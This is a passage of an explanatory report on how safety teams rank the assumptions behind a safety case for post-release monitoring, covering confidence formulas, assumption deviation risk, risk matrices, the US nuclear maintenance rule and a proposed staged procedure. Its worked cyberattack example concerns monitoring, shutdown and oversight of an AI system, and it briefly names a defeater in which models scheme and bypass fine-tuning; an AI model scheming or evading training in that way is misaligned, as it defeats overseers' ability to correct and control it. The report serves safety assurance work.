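The weighted average is 90.5%. Hazard 1 comes first on both measures, but Hazard 2 and the other cases swap places. The other cases deserve more work before release because confidence in them is lowest. After release, Hazard 2 deserves more attention because three times as much of the risk depends on controlling it.

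The step also has a sideclaim that the three categories are complete and don't overlap. Confidence in it is 99%, which lowers the total to 89.6%. Making the sideclaim certain would add only 0.9 points, less than making any of the categories certain, so it ranks last for strengthening. But if it failed, the step would lose all 89.6 points, so it ranks first for monitoring.

The weights largely determine the ranking by loss, as in the averaging method of Denney and colleagues, but here they have a definite meaning and a team can compare them with real incidents. If the other cases accounted for 30% of the risk and Hazard 1 for only 40%, total confidence before the sideclaim would fall by two points, to 88.5%, but the loss on failure for the other cases would triple, from 8 points to 24. A team that tracked only the total would probably not notice that its monitoring list was out of date.

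If an indicator showed that the developer had lost control of Hazard 2, the formula would still give about 61%, even though the argument would already have failed the logical check. The loss on failure still helps in deciding in advance what to watch, because it measures how much of the risk would lose its safety argument.

### Ranking across several steps

To build a real monitoring list, the analyst has to compare assumptions from different parts of the argument. The analyst does this by multiplying the loss within a step by the sensitivity of each step above it. If unreachable code is Hazard 2 in the second example, so that its confidence is 89.55% instead of 95%, confidence in the top claim is 88.0%.

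| Assumption | Gain on confirmation (points) | Loss on failure (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete and has no overlaps | 0.9 | 88.0 |
| Hazard 1 is under control | 5.9 | 53.5 |
| Testing and static analysis are diverse enough | 3.0 | 26.6 |
| Other cases are under control | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| Testing shows there is no unreachable code | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Static analysis shows the same | 0.1 | 1.2 |

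Plain multiplication would give all six assumptions the same loss on failure. The new formulas separate them by accounting for how much of the risk each assumption covers and whether it has a backup.

This is still not the final monitoring list, because the formulas leave out how likely each assumption is to change. The numbers also say little about how bad a failure would be. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that turns confidence into risk:

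risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

Here *P* is the confidence in the argument. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is one in a million if the argument is right and one in a thousand if it is wrong. With 88% confidence, the overall chance is about 1.2 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the 12% of doubt. If Hazard 1 got out of control, confidence would drop to 34.5% and the overall chance would rise to about 6.6 in 10,000. But the formula uses the same accident probability however the argument is wrong, so each lost percentage point of confidence adds the same risk, whether the failed assumption leads to a brief outage or a disaster.

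### The cyberattack fragment again

The new formulas do not break every tie. Bloomfield and Rushby return to the cyberattack fragment, where confidence in detection, revision and shutdown is 48%, 81% and 56%, including the sideclaims on their evidence. Summing the doubts gives zero confidence, while multiplying the confidences gives 21.8% before the sideclaim on the whole step is included.

They conclude that multiplication is exactly right here because the fragment is cumulative. Revision has to happen within five days of a detection, so the confidence in revision is already conditional on the detection. All the statements are necessary, and they still have the same loss on failure.

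The cumulative structure affects what a team can observe. If nobody detects an attack, nobody revises the safety case or shuts the system down in response, so the team gets no new readings for either step. An empty record for these steps might mean that there were no attacks, or that detection has stopped working. Regular, realistic drills would provide readings during periods when no attacks are detected.

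### Four classes of residual doubt

Some doubts remain because removing them would be impossible or too expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these residual doubts into four classes by how likely the team is to have misjudged a doubt and how bad the consequences could be. The last column below adds what each class could mean for monitoring.

| Class | Meaning | Treatment before release | Possible treatment after release |
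|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the acceptable risk | Eliminate or mitigate it | Monitor the mitigation |
| Minor | One is acceptable, but many together might not be | Keep track of the number | Count new cases |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and total severity are acceptable | Accept the group | Set an alarm for when the group grows too large |
| Negligible | Even many similar doubts are acceptable | Accept them | Usually no monitoring |

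This gives a coarse ranking without precise probabilities. The ranking has three levels, because "manageable" describes a group of minor doubts, not a level between minor and negligible.

A typical minor doubt arises in static analysis when the tool can't determine whether a piece of code is correct and a person has to review it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 such cases might be acceptable but 100 would not. If each case had an independent 0.1% chance of hiding a serious fault, the chance that at least one did would be about 1% for 10 cases and 9.5% for 100. A software update that added 50 cases could therefore make the group unacceptable, even if reviewers had judged each case correctly.

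By default, Bloomfield and Rushby leave residual doubts out of the calculation, on the grounds that the team has already shown them to be insignificant. That is reasonable for a release decision, but a monitoring list based on the same calculation would omit every doubt the team knowingly accepted. To include a residual doubt, the team can use Bloomfield and Rushby's alternative and enter its own confidence that the doubt will have no impact.

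One Assurance 2.0 example shows why this may be worth doing. A system can cope with the failure of one sensor, and past experience suggests that two will almost never fail on the same mission, so the team accepts the remaining doubt. If the sensors fail independently and each later becomes twice as likely to fail, the chance of losing two on one mission roughly quadruples. Single failures do no harm by themselves, but counting them would reveal the change long before the first double failure.

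## How can assumptions be ranked by the likelihood and severity of their failure?

How much an assumption's failure would reduce confidence in a safety case is separate from how much harm it could cause. An assumption central to the argument can concern a hazard that causes only bruises, while a peripheral one may concern a fire. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes the release decision as depending on both the estimated confidence and the potential consequences of being wrong. For monitoring, a team also needs to know how likely each assumption is to fail while the system is in use.

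The risk formula from the last section can take severity into account if each assumption gets its own estimate of harm:

*R* = *P*(ok) × *R*(ok) + (1 − *P*(ok)) × *R*(not ok)

Here *P*(ok) is the confidence in the argument, *R*(ok) is the risk if the argument is right, and *R*(not ok) is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose a hospital uses a robot to deliver supplies, and confidence in the robot's safety case is 0.9. If the argument is right, the expected harm is $1,000 a year, with every kind of harm expressed in money. Two of the assumptions are that staff keep the corridors clear and that the supplier doesn't change the battery.

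| | Corridors stay clear | Battery stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| *P*(ok) if the assumption fails | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| *R*(not ok), per year | $20,000 (bruises) | $2 million (a fire) |
| *R* after the failure, per year | $18,100 | $600,700 |
| Chance that the assumption fails this year | 30% | 1% |
| Chance × *R* | $5,430 | $6,007 |

The corridors rank first on loss on failure, at 0.8 against 0.2 for the battery. The expected harm after a battery change is 33 times as large, but the corridors are 30 times as likely to be the problem. When likelihood and harm are combined, the battery therefore ranks slightly higher.

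For rare disasters, *R*(not ok) can outweigh everything else. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's calculated probability of a catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the calculation gives one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the possible flaw adds one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk.

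Severity also depends on how long a failure goes unnoticed. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) notes that a faulty system may run for a long time without meeting the conditions that trigger its fault. If a system has a probability *f* of failing on each use, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose a broken assumption gives a system a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each use, and the system is used ten times a day. If the team notices the broken assumption after a week, the chance that the system has already failed is about 7%. If they notice after a year, it is about 97%. There is therefore more reason to create an indicator for an assumption whose failure would otherwise stay hidden for a year than for one whose failure everybody would see the same day.

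### Assumption deviation risk

Engineers who calculate accident probabilities have a similar problem, because their models also rest on assumptions. In 2013 the risk researcher Terje Aven proposed assessing "assumption deviation risk", the risk that real conditions differ from the assumed ones. The assessment covers the size of a deviation, its likelihood, its effect on the result, and the strength of the knowledge behind these judgements. *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, by Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, builds on a 2017 version by Khorsandi and Aven. It applies the extended method to flooding at a nuclear power plant, using a model from the French electricity company EDF.

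The extended method has nine steps. The example here is the assumption that if a river flood brings debris that clogs the plant's water intake, operators can neither predict the clogging nor filter out the debris.

1. List the assumptions and label each one optimistic, best judgement or conservative. The clogging assumption is conservative, since it overstates the risk.
2. Find the numbers in the model that each assumption affects. Here they are the probability of losing a cooling system and the probability that a set of backup pumps all fail together.
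3. Estimate how likely the assumption is to be wrong. EDF's experts said 70%, because rivers usually rise gradually, operators can clean the filters, and they had dealt with clogging before.
4. Estimate the size of the deviation as a percentage of the assumed value, with a plus sign for deviations towards danger. The value here is −90%. (The paper also gives −50% in one place, but the final rating is the same.)
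5. Score the knowledge behind these estimates from 1 to 3 on five criteria, then take a weighted average. Understanding of the phenomenon has a weight of 0.42, and the other criteria (data, realism, agreement among experts, and their competence) have between 0.13 and 0.16 each. The clogging assumption scores 1.29, which counts as weak.
6. Decide whether the aim is to meet a safety limit or to compare options.
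7. Set the limit. The case study uses an artificial one of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, for illustration.
8. Calculate the margin to the limit, as in the aircraft braking example, with all the affected numbers rising by the same percentage. The margin here is 26.4%.
9. Follow a flow diagram to one of three ratings: very critical, not very critical or not critical.

The clogging assumption is rated "not very critical". The deviation is towards safety, so the plant should stay within the limit, but the knowledge behind that judgement is weak. The team can rely on the assumption unless several others have the same rating.

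| Assumption | Type | Chance of deviation | Size of deviation | Margin | Knowledge | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure to close certain valves disables the whole emergency feedwater system | Conservative | 95% | −90% | No limit | Weak | Not very critical |
| A flood is certain to cause clogging | Best judgement | 30% | +90% | 35.1% | Moderate | Very critical |
| Operators cannot predict or filter clogging | Conservative | 70% | −90% | 26.4% | Weak | Not very critical |
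| Clogging disables the cooling system | Best judgement | 5% | +5% | 26.4% | Strong | Not critical |
| Past data can be extrapolated to floods larger than any on record | Best judgement | 50% | +50% | 24.2% | Strong | Very critical |
| Equipment fails once water reaches its base | Conservative | 90% | −70% | 20.4% | Weak | Not very critical |
| Water fills the building once it rises above the barriers | Best judgement | 40% | +30% | 20.4% | Moderate | Very critical |
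| The plant's two units cannot help each other | Conservative | 20% | −30% | 870% | Weak | Not very critical |
| Statistical models can predict river floods | Optimistic | 40% | +30% | 24.2% | Moderate | Very critical |
| A predicted flood doesn't make emergency shutdown more likely to fail | Best judgement | 5% | +5% | 24.2% | Strong | Not critical |

All four "very critical" assumptions have an estimated deviation larger than their margin. The other six stay within it, and their ratings follow the strength of the knowledge. The likelihood of a deviation makes no difference to any of the ten ratings. The valve assumption is 95% likely to be wrong, but only in the safe direction, so there is little reason to monitor it. (This changes when comparing options, where too much caution about one option can make a more dangerous one look better.)

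Two of the "very critical" ratings are doubtful. One relies on a deviation of +90% in the probability of clogging, but the model already treats clogging as certain, so the true probability can only be lower and the deviation probably has the wrong sign. The other, for the statistical models, relies on a margin of 24.2%, which conflicts with the structure of the model. Loss of cooling through clogging is in all five of the model's minimal cut sets, so the total risk rises in direct proportion to its probability, and no other single event can have a smaller margin than its 35.1%. The 24.2% is for a flood event that is in only one set. Its margin should be at least 35.1%, so a deviation of 30% would stay within the limit. The paper's closing list of actions also swaps the top and bottom ratings, so anyone who followed it would trust the four "very critical" assumptions and re-examine the two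 safest.

The most useful parts for monitoring are the margin, which can serve as an alarm threshold, and the separate knowledge score, which shows where more data would help, as ignorance does in Dempster–Shafer theory. However, the method covers only assumptions that change a number in the model, so it would not rate "All hazards have been identified". Bani-Mustafa and colleagues also acknowledge that they analyse one assumption at a time, so two individually tolerable deviations could together exceed the limit.

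### Assumption-based planning

The think tank RAND developed a method for the US Army that needs no probabilities. The Army was planning up to 30 years ahead, and extrapolating from current trends was working poorly. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead start with an existing plan and look for the assumptions that could undo it.

The first test is to negate an assumption and see whether the plan would have to change significantly. One Army concept assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. This mattered a great deal to the Army, but its operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so the assumption failed the test. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective passed, because the concept would have serious problems if they were not. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls assumptions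 that pass this test "load-bearing".

The Army's planners had stated only 15 of the concept's 23 assumptions. In a published sample of the 23, only unstated assumptions arguably passed the test. This is one team's judgement of one concept, but it suggests that a monitoring list built solely from the boxes labelled "assumption" could miss assumptions that pass the test.

An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the planning period. The team has to fix the period first, because every assumption is vulnerable over a long enough time. For a safety case, the natural choice is the time until the next full review. The event only has to be plausible, so the team doesn't need to agree on whether its probability is 2% or 10%.

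Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable get signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing or in danger. Dewar gives the example of a dinner on a restaurant patio, which depends on good weather. A forecast of rain that morning is a signpost that leaves time to book a table indoors. Many safety performance indicators show a problem only once it has begun. A count of late attack alerts, for example, rises only after detection has already been slow, whereas reports of a new attack method at other companies could warn the developer beforehand. Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost should be unambiguous and hard for an adversary to fake, which matters when attackers are trying to stay hidden.

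Planners also prepare "shaping" actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and "hedging" actions, which prepare for its failure. If the assumption is that the car won't break down on the way to dinner, having it repaired beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. An assumption with a good hedge is less urgent to monitor, provided that the hedge still works.

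The evidence for the method is mostly anecdotal. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans, in late 2000, seemed to take continued economic growth for granted. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar concedes that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented.

*Creating risk management strategies based on uncertain assumptions* (Berner and Flage, 2017) combines this approach with the one in the flooding study, for decisions with long-term effects such as how to plug and abandon an old oil well. Berner and Flage's earlier work sorts uncertain assumptions into six classes, each with its own strategy.

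### A priority score for defeaters

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* combines likelihood with impact when it decides which defeaters a team should investigate first. Doubts about a step of reasoning come before all others, because they can make the argument unsound. Next come defeaters that would force the team to restructure the argument or make wide changes to the system. The rest get a score:

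score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) ÷ (*w*₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the defeater is valid, and impact is the rise in confidence in the top claim if the team refutes the defeater. Effort is a subjective estimate, from 0 to 1, of the work needed to settle whether the defeater is valid. The team chooses the three weights, which are all 1 in the worked example from the cyberattack fragment. The table compares the score with a simple product, probability × impact ÷ effort, and shows both again with the two impact values swapped.

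| | Doubt about detection | Doubt about shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Published score | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| Published score, impacts swapped | 1.30 | 0.91 |
| Product | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Product, impacts swapped | 0.038 | 0.065 |

Impact has little effect on the published score, which adds probability and impact, because the probabilities are about ten times as large as the impacts. The doubt about detection ranks well above the doubt about shutdown even when the shutdown doubt has the larger impact. The shutdown doubt would need an impact of about 0.46 to rank equally, but complete certainty about the shutdown subclaim would add only 0.044. If the score multiplies probability by impact instead, swapping the two impacts reverses the order, as it should if impact matters.

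The paper recognises the difference in size and recommends a sensitivity analysis to choose the weights. A weight of 10 on impact would be just enough for the swap to reverse the order, with scores of 1.75 for detection and 1.81 for shutdown. The paper also suggests that a team with few resources may care more about effort, but changing the effort weight, *w*₃, never changes the order because it divides every score by the same number.

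Neither formula suits monitoring as it stands, because impact here means the gain if an assumption is confirmed. Even the product multiplies the chance that a doubt is valid by the benefit of finding it invalid, which is an odd mixture. A monitoring score should multiply the loss if the assumption fails by the chance that it will fail before the next review and by the harm that would follow. The effort should be the cost of running an indicator.

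It is also debatable whether the example should have reached the scoring stage. The paper scores the two defeaters on the grounds that neither affects a reasoning step. But it lists the doubt about shutdown as an attack on a sideclaim, and a sideclaim is part of a reasoning step. On that reading, the shutdown doubt ranks first regardless of its score.

The rule that doubts about reasoning come first makes sense before release, when a gap in the logic could invalidate the whole case. After release, a purely logical gap needs no more monitoring than a proof about unchanged code, but a sideclaim about the outside world may still deserve a high rank.

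### Risk matrices and multiplied scores

Many organisations rank risks with a matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox shows that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The ratings can be worse than random when the more severe failures are less likely.

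A two-by-two matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and a risk is low if both are below 0.5 and medium if only one is above 0.5. Suppose also that the likelihood and severity of each failure add up to 0.75. A failure with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low, and the product of the two is 0.14. A failure with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is medium, but its product is only 0.09. Under this condition, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one, so ranking the failures at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

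This pattern is common in safety work because engineers try to create it. Rushby says that severity and frequency should be inversely related, with severe failures being very rare. A matrix is therefore least reliable for ranking the assumptions of a well-designed system.

Multiplying scores has a related fault. Failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method, often rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings. These ratings are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not distances, so a severity of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2. For example, US aircraft guidance, which Rushby describes, suggests limiting the probability of catastrophic failures to about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and that of failures in the next category down to 10⁻⁷. If these limits reflect how bad the failures are, a catastrophic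 failure is about 100 times as serious as one in the next category, even though the two would score 5 and 4 on a five-point scale.

Multiplying likelihood and severity scores can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose each point of likelihood means ten times as likely, and each point of severity means a hundred times as serious. A catastrophic failure with a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 2 scores 10, while a failure with a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 3 scores 12. The second is ten times as likely but a hundredth as serious, so the first is the larger risk by a factor of ten. When each point stands for a fixed multiple, the team should add the points instead of multiplying them. Each severity point counts double here because a factor of 100 is two factors of ten. The totals are then 2 + 10 = 12 and 3 + 8 = 11, which is the right order.

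The detection rating causes another problem for monitoring. It raises the priority of failures that are hard to detect, which is sensible while engineers can still change the design. But putting a failure at the top of a monitoring list doesn't help if no indicator could reveal it in time.

Defenders of matrices reply that they are quick and easy to explain, that they get people with different expertise to discuss the same risks, and that exact probabilities would often be guesses anyway. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues similarly argue that the fixed rules in their flow diagrams make a review of many assumptions more transparent and efficient, although they concede that the result is "mechanical". Their probability bands have the usual weakness of categories, since 20% and 21% chances of deviation fall into different levels while 31% and 100% share one.

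Past failures illustrate the risks of both verbal and numerical estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby note that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

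The defence is convincing for a first sort, where a matrix only has to separate the clearly trivial assumptions from the rest, but much weaker for choosing among the assumptions near the top. A team can give those assumptions rough ranges for likelihood and severity, such as a 1% to 5% chance of failure this year and $1 million to $3 million of harm. This takes little more work than picking a cell, and anyone can check the ranges against what later happens.

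## How can a team turn hundreds of assumptions into a monitoring list?

Rough ranges for likelihood and severity are workable for ten assumptions, but a real safety case has far more than ten. Diemert gives node counts for six published arguments, including one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. The counts run from 261 to 503, with an average of 370. (The totals appear to count residual defeaters twice. Without the double counting, the average is about 354.)

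The average argument has 144 claims, 110 pieces of evidence and 99 defeaters. Each piece of evidence depends on at least one assumption, for example that the testers used the right version. Each refuted defeater depends on the refutation still being true, and reasoning steps add sideclaims. So 300 assumptions is a realistic number for one safety case, before counting the unstated ones.

### What scale does to the methods

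Suppose a safety case depends on all 300 of its assumptions, and an assessor is 99% sure of each. If the assumptions are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to be about 99.98% sure of every assumption, and nobody can distinguish 99.98% from 99.95% by judgement. Adding up the doubts instead gives an even lower confidence, which reaches zero after 100 assumptions with 1% doubt each.

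A team could avoid assigning numbers by comparing assumptions two at a time and deciding which matters more. But 300 assumptions form 44,850 pairs, and comparing them all would take almost 750 hours at a minute per pair.

The total also depends on how finely a team divides its claims. When Diemert splits one hazard claim with 0.9 confidence into four smaller claims, each also at 0.9, multiplying them lowers the result to 0.656, although the system hasn't changed. A consistent assessor would raise the confidence in each smaller claim to about 0.974, but few people are likely to do this by instinct.

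Diemert estimates that entering the numbers for an argument of about 350 nodes would take 14 hours with noisy gates, if software fills in most of the defaults. Under the same conditions, the estimates are 735 decisions and 26 hours for the Dempster–Shafer method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, and 416 decisions and 24 hours for Certus. (The stated half-minute per decision and five minutes per piece of evidence give about 13 hours for Certus, not 24.) Diemert chose these times by intuition and warns against using them as real estimates. Even if the work took twice as long, it would need only a week or so. It is harder to tell whether the numbers would mean anything.

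### What practitioners use instead

Many people who write safety cases are sceptical of quantitative methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 practitioners, who had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Thirteen had a negative opinion of these methods, one had a positive opinion, two had no opinion and three gave unclear answers.

Some of the critics did not trust the methods to produce correct results. A few argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers who rightly trust numbers elsewhere in engineering might trust this one too. One expected a regulator who heard "86% confidence" to ask for proof of the 86%. Another doubted that people who understand a process well can turn that understanding into a number. Thirteen of the 19 named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence by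 any method, and nine worried that different assessors would reach different results.

Only two of the 19 interviewees had used a quantitative method on a real system. One had the only positive opinion, and the other's opinion was unclear. Eleven of the 13 critics knew about the methods but had never used them on a real system. The researchers also recruited from their own professional networks. The interviews are therefore good evidence that a monitoring list based only on calculated confidence would meet resistance, but weak evidence about whether the list would be wrong.

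Objections to the exact figures matter less for monitoring, because a list needs only an order and nobody has to defend a figure like 86% to a regulator. But the order still depends on the team's judgements, so the doubts about those judgements apply in full.

All 19 practitioners interviewed rely on review, 12 use defeaters, and nine use checklists, often drawn from standards such as UL 4600. One practitioner described an organisation that had already written a safety case for each release. When it first looked for defeaters systematically, it found about 25 new problems, about 12 of which were hard to fix. Interviewees complained that there is no rule for when to stop looking.

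These methods all produce candidates for a ranking, but none of them ranks the assumptions. If a defeater took weeks to refute, or two reviewers still disagree about it, the assumption behind it probably belongs near the top of the list.

### Getting usable judgements

The practitioner who liked quantitative methods had found that experts give better answers when they have something to react to. The analyst offers a starting estimate, even an arbitrary one, and asks how the evidence should change it. The experts may then stay too close to that first number, a bias called anchoring.

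The Delphi method is meant to limit the influence of any one person. Experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* replaces the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. Each copy plays one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The process stops after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers falls below 10 percentage points. The final estimate is an average weighted toward the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

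The paper tests the method on 100 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The copies were better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning their probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. The paper also uses the method to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack safety case is valid. Seven estimates fall between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, for the defeater that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, is 19%.

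Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 points. That is precise enough to separate the eighth defeater from the rest. But four of the others lie between 66% and 69%, so a single run could put them in almost any order.

Fifty copies of one model share the same training data and blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The weighting favours copies whose answers never change, whether or not those answers are right. Some of the largest differences from the human forecasts were on political and organisational questions, where recent events matter. Whether managers will switch off a profitable system under pressure is a question of that kind.

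The copies still seem useful for sorting assumptions. They tended to disagree more on the questions they got wrong, although the evidence for this is borderline (*p* = 0.053). A team could have models assess the assumptions first, then send those with the widest disagreement to human experts. The paper recommends combining models and experts.

When choosing which assumptions to monitor, a team should consider how likely each one is to fail before the next review, not whether a doubt about it is valid now. Diemert recommends setting the criteria for continued operation immediately after the decision to deploy. A team that waits for readings may be tempted to choose a threshold that the system already meets.

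### How US nuclear plants choose what to monitor

Nuclear plants have too much equipment to track item by item, and US plants have a formal way of choosing what to track. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its maintenance rule in 1991, to take effect in 1996. According to NRC (1997), the rule is brief, and an industry guideline supplies the details. NRC (2018) endorses an updated version of that guideline.

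Plants first decide which equipment the rule covers. The rule covers safety equipment and other equipment that helps in an accident, appears in emergency procedures, or could disable a safety system or shut down the reactor if it fails. The NRC reviewed nine pilot sites and found that the plants were generally thorough at this stage.

Next, analysts calculate which equipment matters most to the core damage frequency, which is how often they expect an accident that damages the reactor core. The guideline uses three tests:

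| Test | Threshold | Equipment it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk achievement worth | 2 or more, so a failure would at least double the core damage frequency | Items the plant can't afford to lose |
| Risk reduction worth | Above 1.005, so perfect reliability would cut the frequency by about 0.5% or more | Items worth improving |
| Share of core damage frequency | Membership of the likeliest minimal cut sets, which together make up about 90% of the frequency | Items involved in the likeliest accidents |

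An expert panel that includes people who know the plant's risk model and people from operations and maintenance then reviews the results and makes the final decision. The panel considers all three tests because each finds a different set of equipment. It can correct for weaknesses in the model, such as cut sets that the software left out. The plant also has to consider equipment that keeps radioactive material contained after core damage, which a ranking by core damage frequency would miss.

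Equipment that the panel considers significant gets its own performance criteria for reliability, availability or physical condition. Standby equipment also gets its own criteria, even if it is less significant, because a failed standby pump looks the same as a working one until somebody tests or needs it. Plant-wide measures, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, cover most of the other equipment. If equipment doesn't meet its criteria, engineers look for the cause and, if necessary, set goals and monitor it more closely until it recovers. Plants have to review these arrangements at least once every refuelling cycle, with no more than two years between reviews.

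Most of this design would suit a safety case, but the thresholds would not. Confidence in the cyberattack fragment is 17.4%, so the failure of any one statement would raise the doubt from 82.6% to 100%, only 1.21 times as much. None of the seven statements would pass the doubling test, even though the argument needs all of them. All seven would pass the test for risk reduction worth. No assumption can double the doubt when confidence in the top claim is below 50%. At 95% confidence, any assumption whose failure would lower confidence by at least five percentage points would at least double the doubt.

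The guideline also lets plants ignore hypothetical failures from interactions between systems if no plant has experienced them. This is defensible in an industry with decades of shared operating records, but for a new kind of AI system it would exclude most of the failures people worry about.

### A staged procedure

A monitoring team can first sort its assumptions with quick yes-or-no questions, then calculate scores only for those that are left. Nuclear plants work this way, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses the same approach to order defeaters. The paper also reports that, as of 2025, this field has no standard guidelines for assessing confidence.

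The table applies this idea to monitoring. The sequence as a whole is a proposal that nobody has tested on a real safety case.

| Stage | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Collect labelled assumptions, sideclaims, conditions on evidence, refuted and residual defeaters, and unstated assumptions | Assurance 2.0; assumption-based planning |
| 2. Sort by consequence | Set aside assumptions whose failure could not contribute to serious harm | Nuclear maintenance rule |
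| 3. Find failure sets | Mark single-point assumptions and pairs that back each other up | Fault tree analysis |
| 4. Group by shared cause | Tag suppliers, data feeds and teams, and group what would fail together | Hobbs and colleagues' tags; use on operations is a proposal |
| 5. Quantify | Estimate loss on failure for the leading groups only | Importance measures; the cut-off is a proposal |
| 6. Choose indicators | Weigh speed of change, observability, warning time and cost | Signposts in assumption-based planning; the combined score is a proposal |
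| 7. Review | Have a panel correct the list, and check some low-ranked assumptions at random | Nuclear expert panels; random checks are a proposal |

The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they shouldn't compile the list alone. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that colleagues outside the team, and then outside reviewers, look for defeaters as well. It also suggests a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the case has failed and looks for the most likely reason. This is a good way to find unstated assumptions.

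Sorting assumptions by consequence can wrongly remove backups from the list, because a backup's failure does no harm by itself. The team should therefore ask how much harm could follow if an assumption and its backup both failed.

Suppose that 120 of the 300 assumptions could contribute to serious harm, and that 70 of those are single points of failure or belong to a pair. Grouping the 70 by shared cause leaves 25 groups. These early stages cut the number of pairwise comparisons from 44,850 to 300, which would take five hours at a minute each.

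For the sixth stage, the team can estimate how much harm each possible indicator would prevent:

harm avoided = chance that the assumption fails this year × harm if nobody notices × chance that the indicator gives warning in time

The table below does this for the cyberattack fragment, with invented numbers and a harm of $20 million in every row. It includes the staffing of the team that detects attacks, revises the safety case and takes the system offline.

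| Assumption | Indicator | Chance of failure | Chance of warning in time | Harm avoided per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response team has enough staff | Gaps in the rota | 20% | 90% | $3.6 million | $20,000 |
| Shutdown works under pressure | Surprise drill every six months | 25% | 50% | $2.5 million | $400,000 |
| Monitoring detects attacks within a day | Reports from victims | 30% | 40% | $2.4 million | $200,000 |
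| Monitoring detects attacks within a day | Hours from attack to alert | 30% | 10% | $0.6 million | $50,000 |
| The evidence has a sound provenance | Yearly audit of records | 1% | 80% | $0.16 million | $100,000 |

Staffing ranks first, although it appears in no box of the argument, because a shortage on the rota is visible weeks before it causes harm and takes almost no effort to check. Detection is the most likely to fail, but its most obvious indicator ranks fourth because missed attacks trigger no alert. Once the effort of monitoring is taken into account, victims' reports rank slightly above the drills.

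The benefits of different indicators can't simply be added together, because one good indicator may cover several assumptions. A drill, for example, could also reveal a shortage of staff. After choosing the best indicator, the team should recalculate how much each of the others would still contribute.

Speed of change affects how often to check as well as what to check. Suppose new kinds of attack arrive at random about once a year, and the shutdown procedure stops working at a random time between drills. With a drill every six months, the next drill comes before the next attack about 79% of the time. With a drill every two years, this falls to 43%. (The table has only 50% for drills because staff may follow the procedure in a drill and ignore it when money is at stake.)

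### Critical assumptions that no measurement can reach

Some assumptions near the top of the list will have no direct indicator. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes an especially awkward example. The cyberattack safety case relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack after release, but nobody can be sure it would recognise them. Accepting that doubt requires a risk assessment covering attacks that nobody can describe. The paper tentatively suggests putting more emphasis on resilience.

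When a team can't measure a problem directly, it can sometimes monitor a side effect. Diemert gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. One residual doubt is that the cruise control might affect the car's other electronics through an unintended pathway. No sensor can measure "unintended pathways", so the indicator is the monthly number of reports of suspected interactions with other systems. If the number exceeds a threshold, belief in the main claim drops from "uncertain" to "very opposed". A number below the threshold never raises belief above "uncertain", which is sensible because many drivers wouldn't notice an interaction or bother to report it. But "uncertain" is too low for deployment in this example, so the team would need better evidence before it could deploy the system and have reports to monitor.

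In other cases it is better to make the argument depend less on the assumption. For example, if managers might resist a shutdown, the developer could give an independent authority oversight of the decision, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests. The team would then need to monitor whether that authority still had the power and staff to act, which is much easier than monitoring how managers would behave in a crisis.

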